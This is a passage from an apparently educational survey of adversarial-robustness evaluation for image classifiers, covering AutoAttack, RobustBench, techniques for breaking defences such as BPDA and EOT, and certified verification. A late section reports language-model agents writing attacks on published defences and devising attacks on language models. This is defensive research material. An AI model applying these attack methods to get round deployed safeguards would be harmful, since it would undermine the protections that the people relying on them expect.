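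The suite needs some changes for models whose output varies randomly between runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB for most of these models, because it stops so near the decision boundary that a small random variation can make the model classify the image correctly again. In nine evaluations of such models, AutoAttack always found a lower accuracy than the original papers reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

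Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not call it the strongest possible attack. Later suites have improved on it. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports an attack that lowers accuracy further than earlier suites do, with about a tenth of the iterations. "Adaptive" here means that the attack chooses starting directions to suit the model, and it needs no knowledge of how a defence works. Better starting directions alone, used with an iterative version of FGSM, reduced the accuracy of a defence called Feature Scatter from 55.00% to 38.24%, but reduced the accuracy of three other models by only 0.65 to 1.12 points.

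### RobustBench and the leading scores

The RobustBench leaderboard applies AutoAttack to more than 120 models. Croce and colleagues restrict which defences can enter so that a fixed suite of attacks is a reasonable test. A model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, must give the same output every time, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust.

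The leaderboard also accepts results from other attacks, including ones designed for a single defence. It shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy, the lowest anyone has demonstrated (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). The table lists the highest-ranked models in RobustBench's downloadable collection in 2026.

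| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ of 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ of 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ of 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ of 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The top CIFAR-10 model for $L_\infty$ comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. But Bunzel gives the top spot to a model with the same architecture plus a component called MeanSparse, at 75.28%. RobustBench's collection lists that model at 73.10%. Bunzel probably used the AutoAttack figures, while the collection uses the best known ones. If so, MeanSparse appears to improve robustness under AutoAttack by about 1.6 points, but a stronger attack reverses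 the order of the two models.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to predict how robustness grows with model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic training data. They predict that accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, and consider it impractical to get there just by training larger models. In a small study, they showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. They attribute this to the attacks, which can stay within the 8/255 budget and still sometimes change an image so much that it no longer fits its original label. Accuracy of 100% at this budget may therefore be neither achievable nor desirable.

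### Signs that an attack is too weak

A tester can often detect a weak attack without knowing the true robust accuracy, because some results are impossible or very unlikely if every attack searches well. The usual checks, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, compare attacks or change their settings.

An iterative attack should fool the classifier on at least as many images as a one-step attack with the same norm and budget, because it can reach every point the single step can and recomputes the gradient at each step. If the one-step attack does better, the gradients near the image may be misleading, or the iterative attack may have a bad step size or too few steps to use its budget. Label leaking can raise accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, so even if the iterative attack fools the classifier on many more images than FGSM does, that does not prove the iterative attack is strong.

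White-box attacks should do better than transfer attacks and attacks that only query the model. An attacker who has the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, so the best possible white-box attack cannot be weaker. Defence 2 fails this check, since Square Attack, which only queries the model, left 20.44% of the images correctly classified, while the best gradient attack left 32.34%. The cross-entropy attack on Defence 3 fails it by more than 50 percentage points.

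Failing this check shows that the gradient attacks missed some adversarial examples, but the model may still be quite robust. Square Attack was the strongest attack in the suite, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested. One of these models had an accuracy of 94.88% under the best gradient attack and 93.96% under the full suite, while a proof of robustness (explained in a later section) guaranteed at least 93.32%. The gradient attack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by between 0.92 and 1.56 points.

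An $L_\infty$ budget of 1 allows an attack to replace an image with any other image, including one that the model assigns to a different class. True robust accuracy at this budget is therefore 0% for any model that uses at least two labels, and any measured accuracy above that is due to the attack's failure. This is one of the few cases in which a tester knows the right answer in advance. A tester can also increase the budget gradually and check that measured accuracy never rises, because true robust accuracy can't rise when the attack gets more freedom. FGSM failed this check in the one-pixel example.

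The test is less demanding at large perturbation budgets. An attack may reduce accuracy to 0% at a budget of 1 only because adversarial examples are so easy to find there, and still miss most of them at 8/255.

A tester can double the number of attack steps or add random restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the search had not finished, and the earlier figure was too high. With clean logit pairing, a tester who stopped at 200 large steps from a single start would have overestimated accuracy by at least 25 percentage points.

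A flat curve does not prove that the attack has found the worst permitted change, though. Croce and Hein ran PGD with several fixed step sizes for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks. The loss levelled off after a few steps at all but the smallest step sizes, yet APGD reached higher losses on the same images. The PGD runs had stopped improving because their settings were poor. More steps of the same attack could not have revealed this, so the tester also has to vary the step size, the loss and the type of attack.

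Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) turned checks of this kind into software in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. Six indicators examine the attack while it runs:

- The gradient is zero or unavailable.
- The loss varies erratically close to the image.
- The attack found an adversarial example on its way but returned a different image.
- The loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
- The attack fooled a substitute model used to compute gradients, but not the model under test.
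- The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

Each indicator has a corresponding fix. For the third, the attack code should return the best image instead of the last one, and for the fourth, the attack needs more steps or a better step size. Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on more than 15 models from three application areas, and used them to find and correct evaluations that had overstated robustness. An attack that triggers none of the indicators can still be weak, for example if it moves smoothly to a poor local maximum and gets stuck there.

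### Scoring attacks over every budget

These checks can expose a bad attack but do not measure how good an apparently sound one is. The AttackBench score, which Cinà and colleagues used to compare attack implementations, does measure this. Scionis and colleagues set it out as a formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_0\,\varepsilon_0 - S}{a_0\,\varepsilon_0 - S^*}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the clean accuracy, $S$ is the area under the attack's accuracy curve, and $S^*$ is the area under the combined curve, which uses the smallest change that any attack in the pool found for each image. Both areas cover budgets from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$, where the combined curve reaches zero.

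The five images from the section on iterative attacks have smallest known distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. The area under the combined curve is the average of these distances, 0.040. If one attack finds the same distances except for 0.03 on the third image and 0.15 on the last, its area is 0.042, because the score only covers distances up to 0.12 and the 0.15 counts as 0.12. With a clean accuracy of 80%, $a_0\varepsilon_0$ is 0.096, and the attack scores (0.096 − 0.042)/(0.096 − 0.040) = 0.054/0.056, or 96.4%.

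Scionis and colleagues used this score to build suites. AttackBench tests each attack separately with the same number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. An attack with a mediocre average may still be useful in a suite if it succeeds on images where the others fail, and some attacks gain almost nothing after their first 100 or 200 queries. Their method starts with an empty suite and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the suite's average score most per added query. It can also use queries for random restarts or for targeting particular wrong classes.

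The suites were chosen using 17 defended models and tested on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. The largest suites use 12,000 queries per image. For the $L_\infty$ norm, more than 60% of these queries are used by a new version of APGD that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, instead of working within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The table compares these suites with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models, and its middle columns count ties as successes for the new suites.

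| Norm | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the standard budget | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $L_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $L_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The results at the standard budget are easier to interpret because AutoAttack does not produce a curve. To get one, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets and join the points with straight lines. At the standard $L_\infty$ budget, which most papers use, AutoAttack was still the better test on eight of the 13 models. It also needed fewer queries, averaging at most 6,691 per image on any held-out model, partly because it stops attacking an image once an attack succeeds. On models with almost no robustness, it finished after about 200 queries. The new suites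 use a larger, fixed number of queries but give a tester the whole curve.

For the $L_2$ norm, even the 4,000-query suite matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard budget. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model at a budget of 3. AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified, the 4,000-query suite left 16.8%, and the 12,000-query suite left 15.5%. AutoAttack therefore overestimated this model's robust accuracy on those images by at least 4.8 points, although nothing suggests that anyone designed the model to evade it.

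### Rankings without a fixed budget

The same study found that rankings of defences depend heavily on the budget. Under the $L_2$ norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Scionis and colleagues therefore compared models by the area under the whole curve of accuracy against budget. They divided each model's area by that of a hypothetical model that is as hard to fool on each image as the best real model for that image.

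The ranking of two CIFAR-10 models depends on the budget. At the standard $L_2$ budget of 0.5, a model trained on $L_\infty$ perturbations had 70.3% accuracy under the 12,000-query suite, and one trained on perturbations in three norms had 58.9%. The second model is more accurate at larger budgets, and its area under the whole curve is slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%. The first is still the better choice for a user who cares only about small perturbations. The area gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the imaginary model fails, so using it means choosing a range of budgets instead of a single one.

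Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce computation when comparing a new defence with an established one. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so they argue that the tester can reject the new model if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's curve after 12,000. The new model would indeed do worse on the 12,000-query suite, but it could still be the more robust of the two. The established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it much further. PixelDefend looked better than an adversarially trained network for this reason.

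The combined curve, which Scionis and colleagues call the "attack frontier", shows only the best results from the attacks in the pool. A suite that scores 99% has therefore almost matched the other attacks tried, but may still be far from finding the smallest adversarial changes that exist. The pool contains only white-box attacks that use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot faithfully evaluate models that hide their gradients. On such a model, every attack could fail on the same images and still receive a nearly perfect score. AutoAttack's Square Attack offers some protection against this, as it did on Defence 2, and Scionis and colleagues note that their method could also include query-only attacks.

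## Attacks designed for one particular defence

A fixed suite of attacks such as AutoAttack works well on an ordinary network, which computes mostly smooth functions and always gives the same output for the same image. But a defence may compress the image before classifying it, which leaves no useful derivative, or alter it at random, or pass it through hundreds of network evaluations in a row. The suite's gradient attacks can then fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

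An adaptive attack uses knowledge of a particular defence to get around it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attacker should design the attack after the defence is complete. If the defenders change anything afterwards, someone has to attack the new version.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Gradient masking can develop during training without anyone intending it, as in networks trained on one-step examples. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the design of a defence necessarily causes it. They describe three kinds:

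- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the network or its preprocessing is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations. A chain of 200 steps that each scale the gradient by 0.9 shrinks it to less than a billionth of its size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it about 190 million times.

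Each kind needs a different technique.

### Replacing a step in the backward pass

Suppose a defence processes the image with a function $g$ and then classifies the result with a network $f$. To get a gradient, the computer runs the model forwards, then works backwards from the output to the pixels, multiplying the derivatives of all the steps. If $g$ rounds pixel values, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the product is too.

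Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps $g$ in the forward pass but replaces it with a similar smooth function in the backward pass. Many preprocessing steps leave the image looking nearly the same, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. This gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

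For example, suppose $g$ rounds a single pixel to the nearest tenth, and the margin is $3-5.5\,g(x)$. A pixel at 0.52 rounds to 0.5, so the margin is 0.25 and the model is right. The true slope is zero, so PGD never moves. BPDA uses the slope without rounding, −5.5, so it raises the pixel. With steps of 0.01, the margin doesn't change at first, but by 0.56 the pixel rounds to 0.6 and the margin falls to −0.3.

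The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that also using the replacement in the forward pass made the attack many times weaker or stopped it from working.

They used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of bits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds six of the ten thresholds. For level $k$ of $l$, the smooth replacement is

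$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x-k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big).$$

Rounding this up gives the actual bits. (The paper rounds down, which would make every bit 0 and must be a slip.)

The developers' attack left a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget. An adversarially trained version had 80% accuracy under the developers' white-box attack but 30% under BPDA, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The developers had trained that version on examples from their own weak attack, so the training did not make it resistant to stronger ones. Their results already included a warning sign, because a transfer attack had reduced its accuracy to 67%, lower than the 80% under their white-box attack.

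### Averaging over the randomness

If a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to each image, the gradient from one run describes only that run. The attacker wants a perturbation that works on average, and can use the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

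Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs of a randomised defence. Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. The sign from a single run is wrong 42% of the time, so a signed step is little better than chance. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign is wrong about 2% of the time.

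One ImageNet defence resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331-pixel frame, giving 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Its developers tested it with an attack that used a small fixed set of these combinations, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids the need to cover every combination by drawing a new random sample at each step. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

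### Going around a long computation

Some defences run an optimisation loop that replaces the image $x$ with a similar, more typical one, $g(x)$. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. To do this, the attacker writes $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function with $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and then optimises $z$.

Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would pass to the classifier unchanged. The actual search for the nearest image is imperfect and altered these examples, so the attack failed. A second attack, using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), succeeded on 45% of images.

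### The defences of ICLR 2018

Nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye and colleagues tested all nine and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

| Defence | Dataset | Obstacle to gradient attacks | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
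| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | No derivative | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | No derivative, randomness | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Classed as shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Very deep computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Very deep computation | 55% |
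| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

The table shows how large the overestimates were, but it does not rank the defences, because the datasets and budgets differ. The strongest input transformations had kept over 60% accuracy in their developers' tests, and PixelDefend had kept 46% with an ordinary classifier. The last two defences kept roughly the accuracy their developers had claimed, which for cascade adversarial training was only 16% at a budget of 0.015.

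Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), for example, says the attacks circumvented all seven defences. Defense-GAN in fact kept more than half of its accuracy.

The entry for stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, also needed a correction because Carlini had reimplemented the defence incorrectly for the 2018 tests. For two years, the published evidence against this defence therefore came from an attack on a different network. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Carlini, 2020) reports that the original attack does not work on the correct version. The defence still fails, because a slightly changed attack that added BPDA reduced the correct version's accuracy to 0.1%.

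### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, researchers began to test their defences routinely with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences, one of them for speech recognition, from three leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers had used adaptive attacks, though at least three had not. The new attacks circumvented all thirteen defences. The table gives six of the results on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for every defence except ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

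| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

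Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so their success against all thirteen is not an estimate of the failure rate for all published defences. However, they chose the defences before knowing the outcomes and reported every result. The developers of twelve defences confirmed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

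Some attacks circumvented a defence without reducing its accuracy to zero. Mixup inference averages the network's outputs over mixtures of the image with other images. It scored 43.9% when re-tested, while the underlying adversarially trained network scored 42.5% without it, so the defence added almost nothing. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, did worse than adversarial training alone.

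The original adaptive attacks failed for several reasons. For Mixup inference, the developers ran several attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations, which does not help much if each attack fails because its gradients are poor. The re-test instead averaged over random mixtures at every step. On ME-Net without adversarial training, accuracy was 35% under BPDA alone and 15% under BPDA with 40 averaged gradients per step.

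Averaging gradients can help an attack even when the model has no randomness. The defence k-Winners-Take-All keeps the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can switch which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between small plateaus, and the gradient on one plateau doesn't show how the loss behaves on the next. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients at 20,000 random points around the current image.

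The attack on ensemble diversity needed no new technique at first. The original evaluation had used ten small steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original image, fooled the classifier on the remaining images.

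### Choosing what to optimise

Some defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them, which a suite that only counts wrong labels cannot test. One detector compares an image's logits with and without added noise. PGD tends to produce examples on which the model is unusually confident, while the Carlini and Wagner attack produces ones so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their label. The detector catches both. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and made the perturbed image's logits match it, by minimising

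$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

The developers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Logit matching reduced it to 17% for one version of the detector and 10% for another. Averaging over the noise as well reduced it to 0%, and the classifier was still wrong every time.

In other cases, the attack maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class its own detector and, in one version, predicts the class whose detector has the highest score. The developers tested it with an attack that maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. That score can rise while the correct class's score rises just as much, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues, who at first thought the developers had done everything right, lowered accuracy from 55% to 37% by targeting each wrong class separately and comparing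 its score with the others.

Tramèr and colleagues began each re-test by working out how the defence was meant to work, then hypothesised why it might still fail and checked those hypotheses against the code. They recommend the simplest attack that addresses the suspected weakness, because simple attacks are easier to debug. One detector's developers had tested it with an attack that combined four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to make a confident adversarial example, then searched along the line between it and the original image for a point that the detector would accept. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, with no detections.

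They also warn against reusing these attacks as templates, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack's results support this warning. It had been run on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded against two of those four, which the adaptive attacks broke completely.

### A front end that defeats AutoAttack

AutoAttack can fail against a network that has no non-differentiable step or very deep loop. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed small denoising networks in front of ordinary image classifiers. Each front end consists of convolutional layers and a skip connection, which adds the input image to the layers' output. Designers normally use skip connections to help gradients flow.

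They froze the classifier's weights and trained only the front end on PGD examples, with a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$ and for at most one pass through the data. The front end barely changed the images, so clean accuracy stayed the same. They then combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one member at random each time it computes a prediction or a gradient.

The results for ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 show what each part contributes. The figures come from 500 images at a budget of 8/255.

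| Model | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0% | 1% | not run |
| Classifier with front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Ensemble of three ordinary classifiers | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Ensemble of three with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack, which does not use gradients. Randomly selecting an ensemble member for each query stops Square Attack but not PGD. Square Attack compares scores before and after a change, and these may come from different members, so the comparison is probably too noisy to guide the search. A model with both defences resists both kinds of attack.

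BPDA works because the front end is close to the identity function. Boytsov and colleagues left the front end out when computing gradients, and nearly all the apparent robustness disappeared.

The ensembles matched or exceeded the best RobustBench scores of the time when they used vision transformers as the classifiers. The AutoAttack column below combines AutoAttack's gradient attacks, averaged over the randomness, with Square Attack.

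| Dataset | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD with BPDA | Best on RobustBench at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 74% | 1% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 54% | 3% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 82% | 63% | 0% | 59.6% |

The samples were small, so the 99% confidence intervals for the AutoAttack scores extend 5 to 9 points either way. This makes the comparison with RobustBench rough, but the gap between the two attacks is much larger than that uncertainty, at 50 points or more.

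Starting from an adversarially trained classifier made the defence falsely appear even more robust. With a training budget of 2/255, the CIFAR-10 ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% on examples computed on the classifiers without their front ends. The first figure should make a tester suspicious, because it is slightly above the level at which Bartoldson and colleagues expect robustness on CIFAR-10 to stop improving. Accuracy also stayed above zero at an $L_\infty$ budget of 1, where an effective attack would have reduced it to zero.

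RobustBench's rules would have kept these randomised ensembles off the leaderboard. But researchers also use AutoAttack outside RobustBench, and Boytsov and colleagues found its warning about randomised models easy to miss. The version of AutoAttack recommended for such models leaves out Square Attack, so it relies entirely on gradients. A model can become random by accident if someone forgets to switch off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables some of a network's units.

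Randomness alone doesn't defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from three different adversarially trained architectures without front ends. Under AutoAttack, these ensembles had accuracies of 29% to 47%, slightly below the average accuracy of their individual members under PGD.

Nobody has explained why this training recipe masks gradients so thoroughly. The gradients did not vanish or overflow, although their extreme values were 10 to 100 times larger than in the ordinary model. One plausible explanation, which Boytsov and colleagues did not test, is the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described for one-step training. With the classifier frozen and only tiny updates allowed, it may be easier for the front end to learn to spoil the training attack than to remove adversarial examples.

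### How much depends on the tester

Adaptive attacks are hard to standardise. Two testers may design different attacks for the same defence and get very different scores. A defence that no expert has examined may keep a high score for years, since developers usually attack their own defences and have little incentive to break them.

These are good reasons to run a fixed suite as well, but its score is not a safe substitute for an attack designed for the defence. Anyone can check a skilled tester's successful attacks, and a failed attack is as hard to interpret when it comes from AutoAttack as when it comes from a tester.

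The usual reply to the objection is that real attackers also adapt. Someone trying to fool a particular classifier has no reason to stop at a published suite of attacks, and will look for weaknesses in the defence. For image classifiers, this argument is mostly about what a claim of security should mean, since Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on the thirteen defences they broke. Still, a defender who claims white-box robustness already assumes an attacker who knows the design.

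### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate every defence. They had fixed tools in mind, whereas an AI agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how well agents based on language models do this. Their benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent must produce perturbed versions of 1,000 images within a fixed budget, and it succeeds if accuracy on them falls below half of clean accuracy.

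The best agent on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. Its progress shows where the difficulties lay:

1. It got 31 defences to run as a function from an image to class scores.
2. It made 22 of those differentiable.
3. It ran a working FGSM attack on 13.
4. It extended the attack to a successful PGD attack on 11.

Many failures had more to do with messy research code than with attack design. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version does not contain. But when a defence had gradients that looked usable but didn't help the attack, the agents never found the fix, and testers need adaptive attacks most for defences of this kind.

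The scores rose quickly. In the version of the paper that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented in July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the simplified ones, while the best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. A perfect score may be impossible, since an agent cannot break a defence that is robust.

Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* reports that agents have devised attacks on language models that outperform existing methods. Expense is unlikely to be an obstacle for image defences, because the early 2025 agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Developers could therefore have an agent attack every new defence before publishing it.

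## Verification and certified accuracy

Even the best attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires proofs that no permitted change to an image can make the model misclassify it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which someone has found such a proof.

An image with a valid proof is robust, so it counts towards true robust accuracy. An image without one may also be robust, because the proof may just be too hard to find. Adding the upper bound from attacks gives

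$$\mathrm{Cert}(\varepsilon) \le \mathrm{Rob}(\varepsilon) \le \mathrm{Acc}_A(\varepsilon).$$

If a model has 60% certified accuracy and 65% accuracy under attack, its true robust accuracy lies between the two, and a better attack can lower the second figure by at most five points. These limits hold only if both figures use the same images, norm and perturbation budget. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified accuracy for $L_2$ changes beside accuracy under an $L_\infty$ attack, so readers can infer little from the distance between its curves about how much either bound could improve.

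A verifier is a program that looks for these proofs by checking whether the smallest margin within the budget is positive. A complete verifier can always determine this if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier calculates a lower bound on the smallest margin, which is faster but may be inconclusive.

### Exact solvers for small networks

A ReLU is off when it outputs zero and on when it passes its input through unchanged. Once a solver fixes whether each unit is on or off, the network is linear, and finding the smallest margin within an $L_\infty$ budget is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

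Suppose a network with two ReLUs has the margin

$$m(\delta) = 1 - 3\max(\delta,0) + 6\max(\delta-0.3,\,0), \qquad -0.4 \le \delta \le 0.4.$$

The second unit cannot be on while the first is off, which leaves three cases. With both units off, the margin is 1. With only the first on, it is $1-3\delta$, which falls to 0.1 at $\delta = 0.3$. With both on, it is $3\delta-0.8$, which is also lowest at $\delta = 0.3$, where it equals 0.1. The smallest margin is therefore 0.1, and since this is positive, the image is robust.

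With $n$ units there are up to $2^n$ cases, too many to list even for a few hundred units. Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids most of them:

1. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and at first ignores the rule that connects them.
2. It uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to look for values that would make the model wrong.
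3. If a ReLU's input and output do not match, it adjusts them and continues.
4. If the same ReLU keeps causing trouble, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
5. If it finds values that satisfy every rule, they describe an adversarial example. If every case turns out to be impossible, the image is robust.

According to Goodfellow and Papernot, the first verifier for neural networks handled one hidden layer with fewer than a dozen units. Reluplex worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, but its running times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished. These networks are now a routine benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verifiers get 116 seconds per question about them. Some successors of Reluplex give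 every ReLU a yes-or-no variable and pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver. However, the verification problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known complete method grows exponentially with network size.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of the incomplete methods. It replaces each pixel value with the interval of values that the budget allows, then calculates an interval for every unit, layer by layer. It calculates the lower end of a weighted sum from the lower ends of inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of inputs with negative weights. After the last layer, the verifier certifies the image if the lowest possible logit for the correct class is higher than the highest possible logit for every other class.

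In the one-pixel example from the FGSM section, the margin is $m(\delta) = 1-6\delta+6\delta^2$ and $\delta$ runs from 0 to $\varepsilon$. The term $-6\delta$ is at least $-6\varepsilon$, and $6\delta^2$ is at least 0, so the interval bound is $1-6\varepsilon$.

| Budget | Interval lower bound | True minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.46 | certified |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | robust but unproved |
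| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | an attack succeeds |

The bound is too low at 0.2 because it takes the worst value of each term separately. The first term is lowest at $\delta = 0.2$ and the second at $\delta = 0$, but $\delta$ cannot have both values at once.

Linear bounds preserve the dependence between the terms. The curve $\delta^2$ lies on or above each of its tangents, and the tangent at 0.2 gives $\delta^2 \ge 0.4\delta-0.04$. Then $m(\delta) \ge 0.76-3.6\delta$, which is at least 0.04 for all $\delta$ up to 0.2, so the point is now certified. The tangent at 0 would again have given a lower bound of −0.2. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, passes linear bounds of this kind through the network and chooses their slopes by gradient ascent.

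If the bound is still negative, a verifier can divide the problem and try again. This is called branch and bound:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this part of the problem is finished.
2. Otherwise, look for an adversarial example. If there is one, stop, because the image is not robust.
3. If neither step settles the question, split this part in two and repeat the procedure on each half.

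With plain interval bounds and a budget of 0.2, halving the range once gives bounds of 0.4 for the lower half and −0.14 for the upper half. Three more splits, each of the piece whose bound is still negative, leave five pieces with bounds of 0.4, 0.16, 0.085, 0.059 and 0.011. All are positive, which certifies the point without any tangents. In a network with thousands of pixel values, splitting the pixel ranges would take far too long, so verifiers usually split on a ReLU instead, with the unit on in one branch and off in the other.

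### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a smoothed version of the network the developer trained, not the original network itself. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the original network on many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common label. The method needs no access to the network's weights, so the network can be any size or design.

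Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label under noise, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an $L_2$ length below

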